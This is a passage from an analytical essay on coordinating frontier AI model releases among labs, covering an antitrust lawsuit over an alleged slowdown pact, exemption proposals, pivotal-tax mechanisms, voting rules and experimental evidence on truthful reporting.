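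Felstead sees some merit in the reply that frontier AI is different because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls largely on people who buy nothing from the labs. A court might therefore view monitored pauses that follow a failed test more favorably. He thinks the prospect of litigation would deter labs regardless. They would face years in court, triple damages, follow-on class actions, and state attorneys general who need not follow federal enforcement policy.

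### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in Northern California. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They argue that the four companies agreed to slow product development and that subscribers will get less for their money.

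Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, describes a complaint that relies on press reports and named executives' public statements, with no internal documents or confidential witnesses. It alleges an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the other leaders' approving replies as the acceptance. They also cite a July 2026 statement, signed by senior employees of several labs, about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

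Amodei's caution about the law has become part of the case against him. He wrote that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman answered that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation, and OpenAI's policy chief said the next day that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs present the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the risk, and the decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent.

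The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. According to Stan, they don't allege that the safety concerns are fake. They want treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial. The companies did not immediately respond when Huamani asked for comment on 19 September, and no court had tested any of the claims by then.

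The plaintiffs' hardest task is probably proving that an agreement existed. Companies may react to the same danger in the same way without conspiring, and approving replies on social media fall far short of a schedule of who will delay what. A VCG procedure would remove that difficulty for future plaintiffs, because the labs would have signed a document binding each of them to hold back a model when the formula's result is against release.

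### Whether to grant an exemption

Felstead opposes a general exemption but wants a narrow legal route for safety work. An earlier article, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026), examines two statutes that Congress could build on. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act applies the rule of reason to qualifying joint research and limits damages to actual losses, but it expressly excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead suggests an exception to that exclusion for restrictions that demonstrably reduce risk, under a transparent process with a time limit and a review. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies that exchange information about cyber threats. A similar exemption for AI would let A tell the other labs about a flaw in its model, but it would not let them jointly hold the model back.

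Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and discuss how safety talks could work until Washington has better leadership. Senator Josh Hawley told a Senate hearing that "there is no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate outside antitrust law, because they could collude to stifle competition.

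In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the question to a group of antitrust experts. Most of the answers in its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) oppose an exemption but welcome guidance from the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission. One contributor notes that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cites the Professional Engineers case and doubts that agencies may weigh safety against competition at all, but still prefers guidance because an agency can withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law. A third wants regulation in advance, arguing that the major developers have shown they won't make their models safe by themselves. At least one would accept an exemption for explicit coordination.

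Companies can ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter stating whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. The department and the Federal Trade Commission also had guidelines on collaboration between competitors, but they withdrew them in December 2024 and have since opened a joint inquiry into new ones.

Guidance would help with joint testing and sharing accident reports, where the legal risk is moderate. It would help much less with a binding hold, because a letter from the Department of Justice does not stop a state attorney general or a private plaintiff from suing. Subscribers brought the Buist case without government help. For labs to bind each other, they need a statute, with limits that address the experts' arguments against exemptions. For a release decision, the statute could cover only one named model, set a maximum length for any hold, and require a published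 reason.

### How sealed reports and payments might look to a court

No court has ruled on a procedure like Clarke's among competitors, so what follows is inference from general antitrust principles.

The mechanism's most damaging feature under antitrust law would probably be that the labs count lost sales as a reason to hold. Lost sales make up 3 of B's loss of 4, and C also expects to lose sales worth 1. If an outside body sets the public term at −4, the total is −2 and the outcome is hold. Without the lost sales of B and C, the total would be +2 and A would release the model. A plaintiff could therefore argue that the labs kept a better product off the market to protect two competitors from losing sales to it, a loss that competitors are expected to bear under antitrust law.

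An economist could answer that A's gain includes the same 4, since A takes those customers from B and C. If the operator leaves the 4 out on both sides, the total is −2 again. This seems right, but it depends on a disputed estimate of where A's customers come from. The labs also couldn't avoid the problem by agreeing to report only risk. B would still lose 4 from a release, so its best report under the tax would still be −4, and it would report its lost sales as risk.

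A court would also ask what customers would lose from a hold. The labs' reports leave out that loss, and only the public term can include it.

Sealing the reports has legal as well as strategic value, because competitors who exchange forecasts can use them to coordinate prices. In *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969), the Supreme Court ruled against an exchange of price information among companies that had not agreed on a price. An operator that keeps every figure secret reduces this danger but does not remove it. From its bill of 7, A can infer that the others reported a combined loss of 7, and over many decisions a lab could learn much about its rivals' businesses.

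How the payments look to a court depends on who receives them. If the taxes go to a national treasury, B and C earn nothing from A's release, which is some evidence that they did not design the procedure to share A's profits. A mechanism that keeps the money among the labs wastes less of it but would look worse, so it may carry more legal risk. If B had to pay A to hold a model back, a court would probably think of *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), where a drug maker paid potential competitors to delay cheaper versions of its product. The Supreme Court declined to presume such payments illegal and said courts should judge them under the rule of reason, but it warned that a large, unexplained payment can be a sign of harm to competition.

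### A statute or a government-run procedure

Felstead thinks the antitrust problem would largely disappear if a statute required developers to stop when a model crossed a set capability threshold, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. The same reasoning should apply to a statute that required labs to report their net values to an agency and obey the result. An antitrust exemption would be weaker because it would permit the labs to run Clarke's procedure without requiring them to, so A could still decline to join and keep its 9.

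The law would also have to set the fallback. It could forbid the release of certain models unless the procedure chose go, and let the procedure continue without any lab that refused to report. A would then get nothing by refusing and 2 by taking part. B, C and E would still lose 8 between them, but they could not do better by staying out. Congress would probably have to authorise the charges explicitly, since an agency cannot create a $7 billion tax on its own.

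The procedure would be easier to defend under antitrust law if a government agency collected the reports, applied the published formula and took responsibility for each decision. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that North Carolina's dental board, which practising dentists controlled, could claim immunity from federal antitrust law only if the state actively supervised it. A standards body controlled by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would be open to the same objection, even if a state gave it official duties. A doctrine that the Supreme Court developed in the 1960s also lets companies lobby government together for rules that hurt their competitors. It might give some protection to the labs' reports to an agency, but it would not cover a private deal about what to report.

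An agency with this much authority could also drop the reports and decide based on safety tests. That would avoid the taxes and the problem of collusion, and a decision based on a failed test is easier to defend in public than one based on a formula. But the agency would have to guess how much a delay would cost the developer, which matters a great deal in close cases, though little when the model is plainly dangerous. A workable combination would be to prohibit models that fail the tests and use the labs' reports only for those that pass but still worry other companies.

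American law would reach only part of the market. Congress could bar a Chinese company from selling a model in the United States, but it could not stop the company from publishing the weights. The European Union also has its own ban on agreements that limit production. Labs that sell in Europe would have to judge for themselves whether a hold based on their own agreement qualified for an exception, and a regulator or court could later disagree.

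## Deciding by vote when no money may change hands

A vote avoids the financial and legal trouble that payments cause. But it doesn't account for how much each lab cares, and labs may gain by misstating their preferences once they have more than two options.

### The yes-or-no vote

In the five-lab example, an honest majority vote blocks the release 3 to 2, with only A and D in favour, although releasing the model is worth 2 more to the group than not releasing it.

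The labs lose less by voting than under the pivotal mechanism, which leaves them 5 worse off than if they had held the model back, assuming A's tax goes to an outsider. In other cases a vote could leave them far worse off. If three labs gained 1 each from a release and two lost 50 each, a majority would approve it, and the five labs together would lose 97.

Majority rule is one of several quota rules, under which the outcome is go if at least k labs vote for it. If k is 1, any lab alone can approve a release, and if k is 5, any lab alone can veto it. Hervé Moulin proved in 1983 that quota rules are the only truthful rules for two options that treat all voters alike, as Gallo (2024) recounts in *Anonymity and strategy-proofness on a domain of single-peaked and single-dipped preferences*. His result assumes that nobody is indifferent. If voters may declare indifference, the quota can also depend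 on how many do. *Anonymous, non-manipulable, binary social choice* (2020) shows that there are 2ⁿ⁺¹ truthful rules for n voters, or 64 for five labs. Under these rules, each additional declaration of indifference either lowers the number of votes needed by one or leaves it unchanged.

The labs could also have unequal votes. Only A can release its model, so A has a veto in practice whatever the quota. A rule that requires A's vote and two others is still truthful, because a vote for go can never cause a hold.

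Changing the quota does not make up for the missing information about stakes. If A gained 6 instead of 9, the total would be −1 and holding the model would be the right decision, but every lab would vote as before. A quota of one or two votes releases the model in both cases, and a higher quota blocks it in both, so every quota produces the wrong decision in one case.

### How many votes a release should need

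Quotas also matter when the labs share an aim and disagree only about the danger. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) discuss this situation in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose each lab tests the model independently, has a 10 percent chance of misjudging it, and votes according to its result.

| Votes needed for go | Chance of releasing a flawed model | Chance of holding a sound model |
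|---|---|---|
| 1 (any lab can release) | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 (majority) | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 (any lab can veto) | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring a second vote removes most of the unilateralist's curse, and a majority removes nearly all of it.

The best quota depends on how bad each of the two errors is. Suppose sound and flawed models are equally common. Each clean test multiplies the odds that the model is sound by nine, and each warning divides them by nine, so a model with three clean tests and two warnings is nine times as likely to be sound as flawed. The labs should therefore release on three votes only if a wrong release is less than nine times as bad as a wrong hold. Four clean tests and one warning raise the odds to 729 to 1, so a quota of four is best if a wrong release is between 9 and 729 times as bad. Above that, every lab should have a veto.

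A ratio above 729 is easy to imagine for a model that might cause a catastrophe. But if all five labs ran the same test and made the same mistakes, the quota would make no difference.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Adding a third option, such as limiting access to vetted customers, restricts which voting rules can be truthful. In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about rules that take each voter's ranking of the options and pick one option without using chance. If at least three options can win and voters may have any preferences, the only truthful rules are dictatorships, in which one particular voter always gets its favourite among the options that can win. The theorem does not apply to majority and quota rules for go and hold because only two outcomes are possible.

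A more elaborate ballot does not help. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, derived the theorem from a result about any procedure in which participants' actions, of whatever kind, together determine the outcome. Among procedures that do not use chance, only trivial ones guarantee every participant a dominant strategy whatever its preferences. VCG mechanisms are possible because they assume restricted preferences, in which every lab would rather pay less and its payoff is its value minus its payment.

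Suppose the five labs again choose between a full release, limited access and a hold. D, which was indifferent between a full release and limited access in the earlier version with money, now slightly prefers a full release. E, which was indifferent between limited access and a hold, now slightly prefers limited access.

| Labs | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | full release | limited access | hold |
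| B and C | hold | limited access | full release |
| E | limited access | hold | full release |

Under plurality voting, each lab names one option and the option with the most votes wins. We assume ties go to a full release. If all five labs vote honestly, a full release and a hold get two votes each, and limited access gets one, from E. The full release wins the tie, which is E's last choice. If E votes for a hold instead, the hold wins 3 to 2.

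B and C also have a reason to vote tactically. If they both switch to limited access while E votes honestly, limited access beats the full release 3 to 2, and they prefer that outcome. But if E switches to a hold at the same time, limited access and the full release tie at two votes each, with one for the hold. The full release wins the tie again, although B, C and E all like it least.

A runoff between the two leading options removes E's problem but gives A a reason to lie. With honest votes, a full release and a hold reach the runoff, and the hold wins with E's support. If A votes for limited access in the first round, the runoff is between limited access and a hold. Limited access wins with the votes of A, D and E, and A prefers it to a hold.

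### Why two options are special

*Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) explains the theorem through blocking coalitions. A coalition blocks an option if its members can stop it from winning by all ranking some other option above it. Suppose that any three of the five labs can do this, and that they rank three options as follows:

- A and B rank z first, x second and y third.
- C ranks x first, y second and z third.
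- D and E rank y first, z second and x third.

A, B and C block y because they all prefer x to y, and C, D and E block z because they all prefer y to z. This leaves x as the winner, although everyone except C prefers z to x. A truthful rule that lets both coalitions block must therefore also let C, their only shared member, block z alone. C cannot have that power under majority rule, because the other four labs would also block x and leave no winner.

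Under a truthful rule, the overlap of two blocking coalitions is also a blocking coalition, and whenever the labs split into two camps, one camp can block. It follows that the smallest blocking coalition is a single lab, which is the dictator. The argument only works with at least three different options, so it does not apply to a choice between go and hold.

The theorem guarantees only that a profitable lie exists in some situation, which might be very rare. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) shows that when preferences are random, a random lie by a random voter succeeds with non-negligible probability under any rule that is far from being a dictatorship and from having only two possible outcomes. Real labs do not have random preferences, so the result does not indicate how often these five would lie, but the rankings that gave E and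 A a reason to lie are quite ordinary.

### The median rule

Truthful voting becomes possible again if the options have a natural order and every lab's preferences are single-peaked along it. This means that each lab has one favourite and, of two options on the same side of that favourite, prefers the nearer one. Here the options run from a hold through limited access to a full release, and all five labs meet the condition.

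Under the median rule, each lab names its favourite, the operator puts the votes in order, and the middle one wins. The votes are hold, hold, limited access, full release and full release, so the outcome is limited access. B would prefer a hold, but it could change the outcome only by voting for a full release, which would then win. In general, a lab can move the median only by voting on the far side of it, which moves the outcome further from what the lab wants.

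Nakada and Yoshimura (2026) note in *Peak-Robust Voting Rules* that, with an odd number of voters, the median also beats every other option in a majority vote. Here A, D and E vote for limited access over a hold, and B, C and E vote for it over a full release. Limited access also has the highest total value in the version with money, but the median rule does not take total value into account and would often choose an option with a lower one.

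Groups cannot manipulate the median rule either. According to *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022), when preferences are single-peaked, any rule that individuals cannot manipulate is also safe from manipulation by groups. B and C could defeat the pivot tax by exaggerating their valuations together, but the median rule doesn't use valuations.

The labs can make the rule more cautious by adding fixed votes. Moulin proved in 1980 that if preferences are single-peaked, every rule that is truthful, treats voters alike and never picks an option that everyone likes less than another takes the median of the n votes and n − 1 fixed ones. Five labs would therefore have four fixed votes, and placing two at each end gives the ordinary median of the labs' votes. If two are instead for a hold, one for limited access and one for a full release, the group allows at least limited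 access only when at least three labs want that much, and a full release only when at least four want it.

The rule also suits a decision about how long to wait. Suppose A wants no delay, D wants one month, E three, C six and B twelve. The median is three months. If the operator took the average instead, honest reports would give 4.4 months, but B could report 50 and get the twelve it wants. Under the median rule, the delay would stay at three months even if B reported 50.

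Nakada and Yoshimura value this insensitivity to extreme votes, much as statisticians value estimates that a few outliers cannot distort. But if the model is dangerous, the extreme vote could come from the only lab that has found a flaw. If B wants twelve months for that reason, the median rule ignores useful evidence.

### Would the labs' preferences be single-peaked?

With three options, a lab's preferences fail to be single-peaked only if it ranks limited access last. Before adopting the median rule, the labs could therefore ask whether any of them might have a reason to do so. Several reasons seem plausible:

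- A might earn little from a few vetted customers while showing its rivals what the model can do. It might then prefer to hold the model and launch it widely later.
- B might depend on the same large customers that would receive limited access. It could then lose almost as many sales as under a full release, without being able to use the model itself.
- A lab that publishes its own models openly might object to a powerful model that only selected companies can use.

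Preferences over the length of a hold are more likely to be single-peaked than preferences over limited access. How much a lab likes limited access may depend more on who the customers are than on how many there are, and customers have no natural order.

If B ranks limited access last, the median rule can give it a reason to vote dishonestly. Suppose B, the lab that most wants to block the model, prefers a hold to a full release and a full release to limited access. If it votes honestly, limited access wins, which is its worst outcome. If it votes for a full release instead, that option has the support of three labs and wins.

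This lie is risky if B does not know how the others will vote. *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (Yoshimura, 2026) measures this protection against lying by the number of other votes a voter must know before it can lie with some chance of gain and no risk of loss. B needs to know three, such as those of A, D and E. If B knew only that A and D wanted a full release, it could not rule out that C and E would both vote for a hold, in which case its lie would turn a hold into a full release.

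Yoshimura proves that no rule in a broad class can give five voters more than three votes of protection. Under these rules, each voter names one option, all voters count equally, an option wins if everybody names it, and switching a vote to the current winner never makes that option lose. The more cautious version of the median rule, with only one fixed vote for a full release, reduces the protection to two votes. Labs tend to know each other's positions on a release, so even three votes may not be much protection.

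A unanimity rule protects even less. Suppose the labs hold the model unless all five name the same other option. If A learns only that E will name limited access, A can name it too without any risk, because a full release can no longer win. Opportunities to lie can be this easy to exploit even when they are rare. When voters outnumber options, this rule leaves fewer situations open to manipulation than any other rule that uses only first choices, treats voters alike and lets every option win.

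Gallo considers voters who have a least favourite location and prefer options further from it, such as people who want a nuclear plant built far from their homes. Economists call these preferences single-dipped, and a lab that ranks limited access last has them. If any voter may have either single-peaked or single-dipped preferences, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies again. With three options, this is because every possible ranking is one or the other.

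Truthful rules become possible again if everyone knows which voters have which kind of preference. In Gallo's version, the voters with single-peaked preferences first narrow the choice to one option or two neighbouring ones, using a median with fixed values. If two remain, everybody votes between them, with separate quotas for the two kinds of voter. The labs would have to know in advance which of them disliked the compromise, and a lab could gain from hiding this.

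### Leaving the choice to chance

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers only rules that do not use chance. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, gives two simple lotteries that are truthful for any preferences:

- Random ballot: the operator draws one lab's ballot and adopts its first choice.
- Random pair: the operator draws two of the options, and the labs decide between them by majority vote, using the rankings they have already submitted.

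If the operator draws one ballot at random, a lab's vote matters only when its ballot is drawn, so the lab wants to have named its true favourite. The operator can instead draw two options at random, which gives the labs an ordinary choice between them.

The two lotteries carry different risks. In the three-option example, a random ballot gives a full release with probability 2/5, limited access with probability 1/5 and a hold with probability 2/5. A random pair gives limited access with probability 2/3 and a hold with probability 1/3. It never gives a full release, because B, C and E rank that last and outvote A and D in any pair that includes it. In the version with money, the random ballot is worth 1.5 to the group on average and the random pair about 2.3, compared with 3.5 for limited access.

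A random ballot is a poor way to decide about a dangerous model, because a single lab that wants a release gets one with probability 1/5 even if the other four expect a disaster. The random pair has a milder defect. Even if all five labs ranked limited access first and a hold second, the operator would draw the pair of full release and hold with probability 1/3, and the labs would get a hold although they all preferred limited access.

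Gibbard proved that every truthful lottery based on voters' rankings is a random mixture of rules in which only one voter matters and rules that allow only two outcomes. If the lottery must also never pick an option that everyone ranks below another, only random dictatorships remain. He considered such mixtures "grossly defective" as ways for a community to decide.

Gibbard's lotteries could still be useful for small decisions, such as the order in which labs get time with a shared evaluator. If a lottery decided a release, a lab that lost would have a strong incentive to leave the agreement, and a government would probably not accept a dangerous outcome chosen at random.

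### Who chooses the two options?

The labs could also agree on two options in advance and use a quota rule. Honest voting is then safe again, but whoever chooses the pair has much of the power. In the three-option example, the majority outcomes are:

| Options on the ballot | Winner | Labs in the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Full release or hold | hold | B, C and E |
| Full release or limited access | limited access | B, C and E |
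| Limited access or hold | limited access | A, D and E |

B and C want limited access left off the ballot because the hold would then win. A prefers a full release but wants limited access included, since no pair of options would give A its first choice. The labs would therefore argue about whether limited access is practical before they argued about the danger.

The power to choose which pair goes to a vote is greater when majorities form a cycle. In the rankings from the argument about blocking coalitions, x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x, so whoever chooses the pair can make any of the three options win.

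The choice of pair must not depend on the labs' votes. If the labs first voted on which pair to use, the two votes together would form one procedure with three possible outcomes. The theorem would then apply to the whole procedure, and some lab would have a reason to vote dishonestly in the first round.

A safety test could determine which two options the labs vote on. If a model fails, they would choose between limited access and a hold, and if it passes, between limited access and a full release. Labs would still have no reason to vote against their true preferences, and a majority could not fully release a model that failed. But whoever sets the pass mark would then have much of the power, as in Alaga and Schuett's pausing scheme.

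### When being decisive is evidence

A yes-or-no vote is truthful if each lab knows which outcome it prefers. When the labs hold separate evidence about the same danger, even labs with identical aims may have a reason to vote against their own evidence. Most versions of the standard argument that majorities judge better than individuals assume that people vote sincerely, meaning for the option their own evidence favours. *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Austen-Smith and Banks, 1996) shows that sincere voting need not be an equilibrium, even if everyone wants the same thing.

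The reason is that a vote matters only when it changes the outcome, and a lab can work out what the others must have seen in that case. Suppose again that each lab's test is right 90 percent of the time, sound and flawed models are equally common, and a wrong release is as bad as a wrong hold. Every lab has a veto. B's test gives a warning, but B's veto changes the outcome only if the other four labs vote for go. If they vote sincerely, their tests were all clean. Even counting B's warning, the model is then 729 times as likely to be sound as flawed, so B should ignore its warning and vote for go.

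If every lab reasoned like this, all five would vote for go whatever their tests found, and their votes would no longer give B any evidence. In this example's equilibrium, therefore, a lab with a clean test always votes for go, and a lab with a warning does so about half the time.

The same reasoning works in reverse if any one lab can release the model. A lab with a clean test knows that its vote matters only if the other four decline to release, which suggests that they saw warnings. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* makes this argument about scientists deciding whether to publish a dangerous discovery. The unilateralist's curse occurs in full only if people act on their own judgement without considering why nobody else has acted.

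| Rule | Chance of releasing a flawed model | Chance of holding a sound model |
|---|---|---|
| Any lab can release | 23% | 5% |
| Majority | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Any lab can veto | 5% | 23% |

Strategic voting reduces the curse from 41 percent to 23 percent, but a majority vote still does far better. Under majority rule, a lab's vote changes the outcome only when the other four labs are split two against two. Their tests then cancel out, so the lab should vote according to its own test.

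When labs vote strategically, a veto no longer provides the safety that seemed to be its main advantage. It lets through 1 flawed model in 20, compared with 1 in 100,000 when they vote sincerely. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) found the same effect in juries. *Convicting the Innocent* shows that requiring a unanimous verdict can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals likely, and that the chance of convicting an innocent defendant may even rise with the size of the jury. The calculation used for the five labs gives a 1 percent chance of releasing a flawed model when two labs have a veto, 5 percent with five and almost 7 percent with ten.

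These figures assume that both errors are equally bad. If a wrong release is more than 729 times as bad as a wrong hold, B should veto the model after a single warning, even if the other four tests were clean. Sincere voting is then an equilibrium under the veto rule. More generally, the quota that best fits the relative harm of the two errors also gives each lab a reason to follow its own test. The case against vetoes is therefore weakest for models that might cause a catastrophe.

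Real voters seem to reason this way to some extent. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites an experiment from 2000 in which individual jurors' votes reflected the strategic effects of unanimity, though the theory predicted the group's verdicts less well.

Juries also talk before they vote, and a jury that cannot agree may cause a mistrial. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds each feature to the model separately. In both cases, it identifies conditions under which sincere voting is an equilibrium and unanimity produces fewer errors than any other rule. For labs, the equivalent of a mistrial could be a split vote that leads to new tests instead of a final hold. B would then have less reason to suppress its warning, because a mistaken veto would cause only a delay.

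Discussion is less reliable among competitors. B would lose sales if the model were released, so it might invent a warning, and A might conceal a real one. Timothy Feddersen says in *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen, 2002) that even for juries, unanimity does not appear to promote discussion as well as some people had thought. A vote also gives A no reason to disclose a flaw, since no payment depends on what A reveals.

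If outside evaluators gave all five labs the same full test results before the vote, a lab could infer nothing more about the danger from the fact that its vote was decisive. Each lab could then vote for the outcome it preferred, and the yes-or-no vote would be truthful again.

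## Do people report truthfully in practice?

Under the pivotal mechanism, no one can do better than by reporting honestly, but many people misreport. In laboratory tests, the share of honest reports has ranged from about 10 percent to about 80 percent, depending largely on what participants knew about their payoffs. Groups often chose correctly anyway, because many misstatements were too small to change the decision.

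To measure honesty, experimenters tell each participant how much an imaginary project is worth to that participant. They pay each participant cash based on this assigned value, the group's decision and any tax, then compare the value each participant reported with the assigned one.

### From one honest report in ten to one in two

Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac (2000), in *Experiments with the Pivot Process for Providing Public Goods*, explained the rule to groups of five or ten people. Each person knew only their own value, which could be positive or negative. About 10 percent of the reports were truthful, and 13 of 20 participants never reported their true value, as Healy (2005) recounts in *Learning Dynamics for Mechanism Design*. The researchers found the failure to report truthfully much more expensive than they had expected and could not explain it. They concluded that the mechanism did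 not warrant "further practical consideration".

Kawagoe and Mori (2001), in *Can the Pivotal Mechanism Induce Truth-Telling?*, suspected that participants could not see why honesty was best. Many false reports do not lower a participant's payoff, so a few rounds of play may not reveal the advantage of honesty. Kawagoe and Mori therefore varied what people learned about their payoffs. Some were given only the rule, some played with many different values, and some were given detailed payoff tables. Playing with many values made the false reports less extreme. The tables raised the share of honest reports from 16 to 47 percent, according to a working paper by Homma, Shen and colleagues (2018), *The Pivotal Mechanism Versus the Voluntary Contribution Mechanism*.

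In an experiment published in 2006, Timothy Cason, Tatsuyoshi Saijo, Tomas Sjöström and Takehiko Yamato had participants in Tokyo and at Purdue University play in pairs. One person in each pair stood to lose 6 from the project and the other to gain 8. Each saw only a payoff table with numbered options, with no explanation of the rule. Both members of the pair chose an honest option in 90 of 180 cases, according to Saijo and Yamato's Japanese article *セキュア遂行* (西條 and 大和, 2007).

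Healy tested a version of VCG that decides how much of a public good to provide. Twenty Caltech undergraduates played 50 rounds in groups of five, with a calculator for trying out hypothetical reports. Each report was two numbers describing how the person's benefit changed with the amount provided. Both numbers were exactly right in 54 percent of all reports and 59 percent of those in the last ten rounds. Honesty varied widely among participants. Half were honest in at least nine of the last ten rounds, while six were honest no more than twice in all 50.

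### How often the group chose correctly

In Cason's experiment, the project was worth a total of 2 to each pair, so it should always have gone ahead. The table sorts the 180 cases by whether the two reports formed an equilibrium, meaning that neither person could have gained by changing their own report.

| Reports | Cases | Project went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 90 | 90 |
| Not both honest, but an equilibrium | 61 | 60 |
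| Not an equilibrium | 29 | 0 |
| Total | 180 | 150 |

Half the pairs contained a false report, but only a sixth made the wrong decision. The gap between honest reporting and good outcomes was even wider in an auction experiment. In *The net effect of advice on strategy-proof mechanisms*, Masuda, Mikami and colleagues (2022) ran Vickrey auctions in which three people bid for two identical objects. Only 20.6 percent of bids were honest, but on average the winners' values added up to 96.7 percent of the highest possible total.

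The protection this offers depends on the margin. Suppose each of the five labs misreports by a random amount, typically about $1 billion in either direction. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the total is typically off by about $2.2 billion. When the true total is +$2 billion, the labs wrongly hold the model about 19 percent of the time. If it were +$10 billion, they would almost never make this mistake. Errors distort the taxes more easily than the decision. A's tax depends on every error in the other four reports, so it would typically be off by about $2 billion, as much as A gains from the procedure.

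Bidding errors in experiments don't always cancel out. When bidders in Masuda's auctions received no advice, 63 percent of bids were above the bidder's true value and 16 percent were below it. If supporters of release exaggerated more than opponents did, the group would release too many models, even if every AI lab meant to follow the rules.

### A simpler rival

Crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter use a much simpler procedure. Each person offers a contribution, and the project goes ahead if the offers cover its cost. Otherwise everyone gets their money back. People have a reason to offer less than the project is worth to them, so in theory this works less reliably than the pivotal mechanism when values are secret.

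Homma and co-authors compared the pivotal mechanism with a contribution procedure, using pairs who knew each other's values. The project cost 20 and was worth 9 to one person and 13 to the other. Under the pivotal mechanism they split the cost equally, so the first lost 1 and the second gained 3 but owed a tax of 1. Under the contribution procedure, offers of 8 and 12 paid for the project and left each person 1 better off, with no tax.

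In the main comparison of the published version, *The pivotal mechanism versus the voluntary contribution mechanism* (2022), participants received an explanation of the rules but no payoff tables. The two mechanisms did not differ significantly in how often pairs made the right decision, but participants ended up with more money under voluntary contributions, which were also less likely to make anyone worse off. In a second comparison, participants received payoff tables, as in the working paper. The pivotal mechanism then led to the right decision significantly more often, at least 93 percent of the time against 79 percent with voluntary contributions, though participants still ended up with more money under voluntary contributions.

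Contributions would be hard to use for deciding on a release. The experimenters announced the cost of 20, but the cost of releasing A's model is mainly the total loss of 8 to B, C and E, which only those labs know. If A and D had to raise enough to cover the losses the others claimed, B would again have a reason to claim a loss of more than 4.

### Why people misreport

One explanation for misreporting is that the rule is confusing. Payoff tables raise honesty, which supports this, but honesty stays far below 100 percent even with them. In Masuda's auctions, more than 60 percent of participants answered all 17 questions about the rules correctly. Among participants who had received no advice, those with perfect scores bid honestly 21 percent of the time, and the rest did so 20 percent of the time. People can evidently understand how their payment is calculated without seeing that honest bidding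 is their best strategy.

Another explanation is that participants learn from results, and false reports often don't reduce their earnings. Healy found that people seemed to respond to what the others had reported over the last five rounds or so. When they lied, they usually chose a report that would have earned as much as the truth against those earlier reports. Half of the false reports lay within 1.3 degrees of the line of such equally profitable reports, and 81 percent lay within 10 degrees. People who learn this way have no reason to switch to the truth, because they would not earn more.

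Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato emphasise a related problem. The pivotal mechanism has many equilibria besides the honest one, and some produce the wrong decision. In the five-lab example, suppose B reports −20 and A, expecting to lose, reports 0, while the others are honest. The total is −23, so the outcome is hold. A would now have to pay 23 to get a release worth 9 to it, so it has no reason to raise its report. B pays nothing and has no reason to change its report either.

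To test this, Cason and his co-authors also ran a VCG mechanism in which honest reporting is the only equilibrium. Two participants chose the level of a public good, and each one's loss grew with the square of the distance from their favourite level. The operator set the level at the average of the two reported favourites and charged each person for the loss this average caused the other. Both participants reported honestly in 146 of 180 cases (81 percent), compared with 50 percent under the pivotal mechanism. Participants in both mechanisms saw only payoff tables, so the complexity of the rules cannot explain the gap.

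The way the two mechanisms treated small lies seems a likelier cause of this result than bad equilibria. Only one of the 180 pairs under the pivotal mechanism ended up in a bad equilibrium, and the other 29 wrong decisions came from reports that were not in equilibrium. When the other person was honest, almost any false report cost money in the mechanism with a single equilibrium, while many false reports cost nothing under the pivotal mechanism.

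Some participants may also have cared about their partners. In the published study by Homma and co-authors, three of the 20 people with the lower value kept reporting too much, which cost them nothing and spared their partner the tax, much as E could spare A. Three of the 20 with the higher value often reported too little and stopped the project, giving up a small gain so that the other person would not lose. Homma and co-authors suggest that a dislike of unequal earnings could explain this underreporting. Competing labs are more likely to want a rival's tax to rise.

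The tax may discourage honesty when the same people play repeatedly. In Cason's experiment, an honest pair earned a total of 420 points, while a pair in one of the bad equilibria earned 476, because the project did not go ahead and nobody paid tax. The five labs are in the same position, since honest reports leave them 5 worse off in total than a hold would.

### Tables, advice and rising prices

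An operator could easily give each lab a calculator like the one in Healy's experiment. Lab A could enter a guess at the other labs' total and see the outcome and its own tax for any report it might make. The calculator would not need to contain anyone's real figures.

Advice can also make people bid more truthfully. Masuda and colleagues told some bidders that they could maximise their earnings by bidding their true values whatever the others did, and asked them to consider whether this was true. The share of honest bids rose from 20.6 to 46.9 percent. To check whether people were simply obeying the experimenter, the researchers gave the same advice in an auction where winners pay their own bids, which makes the advice false. Honest bidding there rose only from 5.8 to 8.3 percent. Subtracting this smaller increase from the first, they attribute about 24 percentage points to the advice itself.

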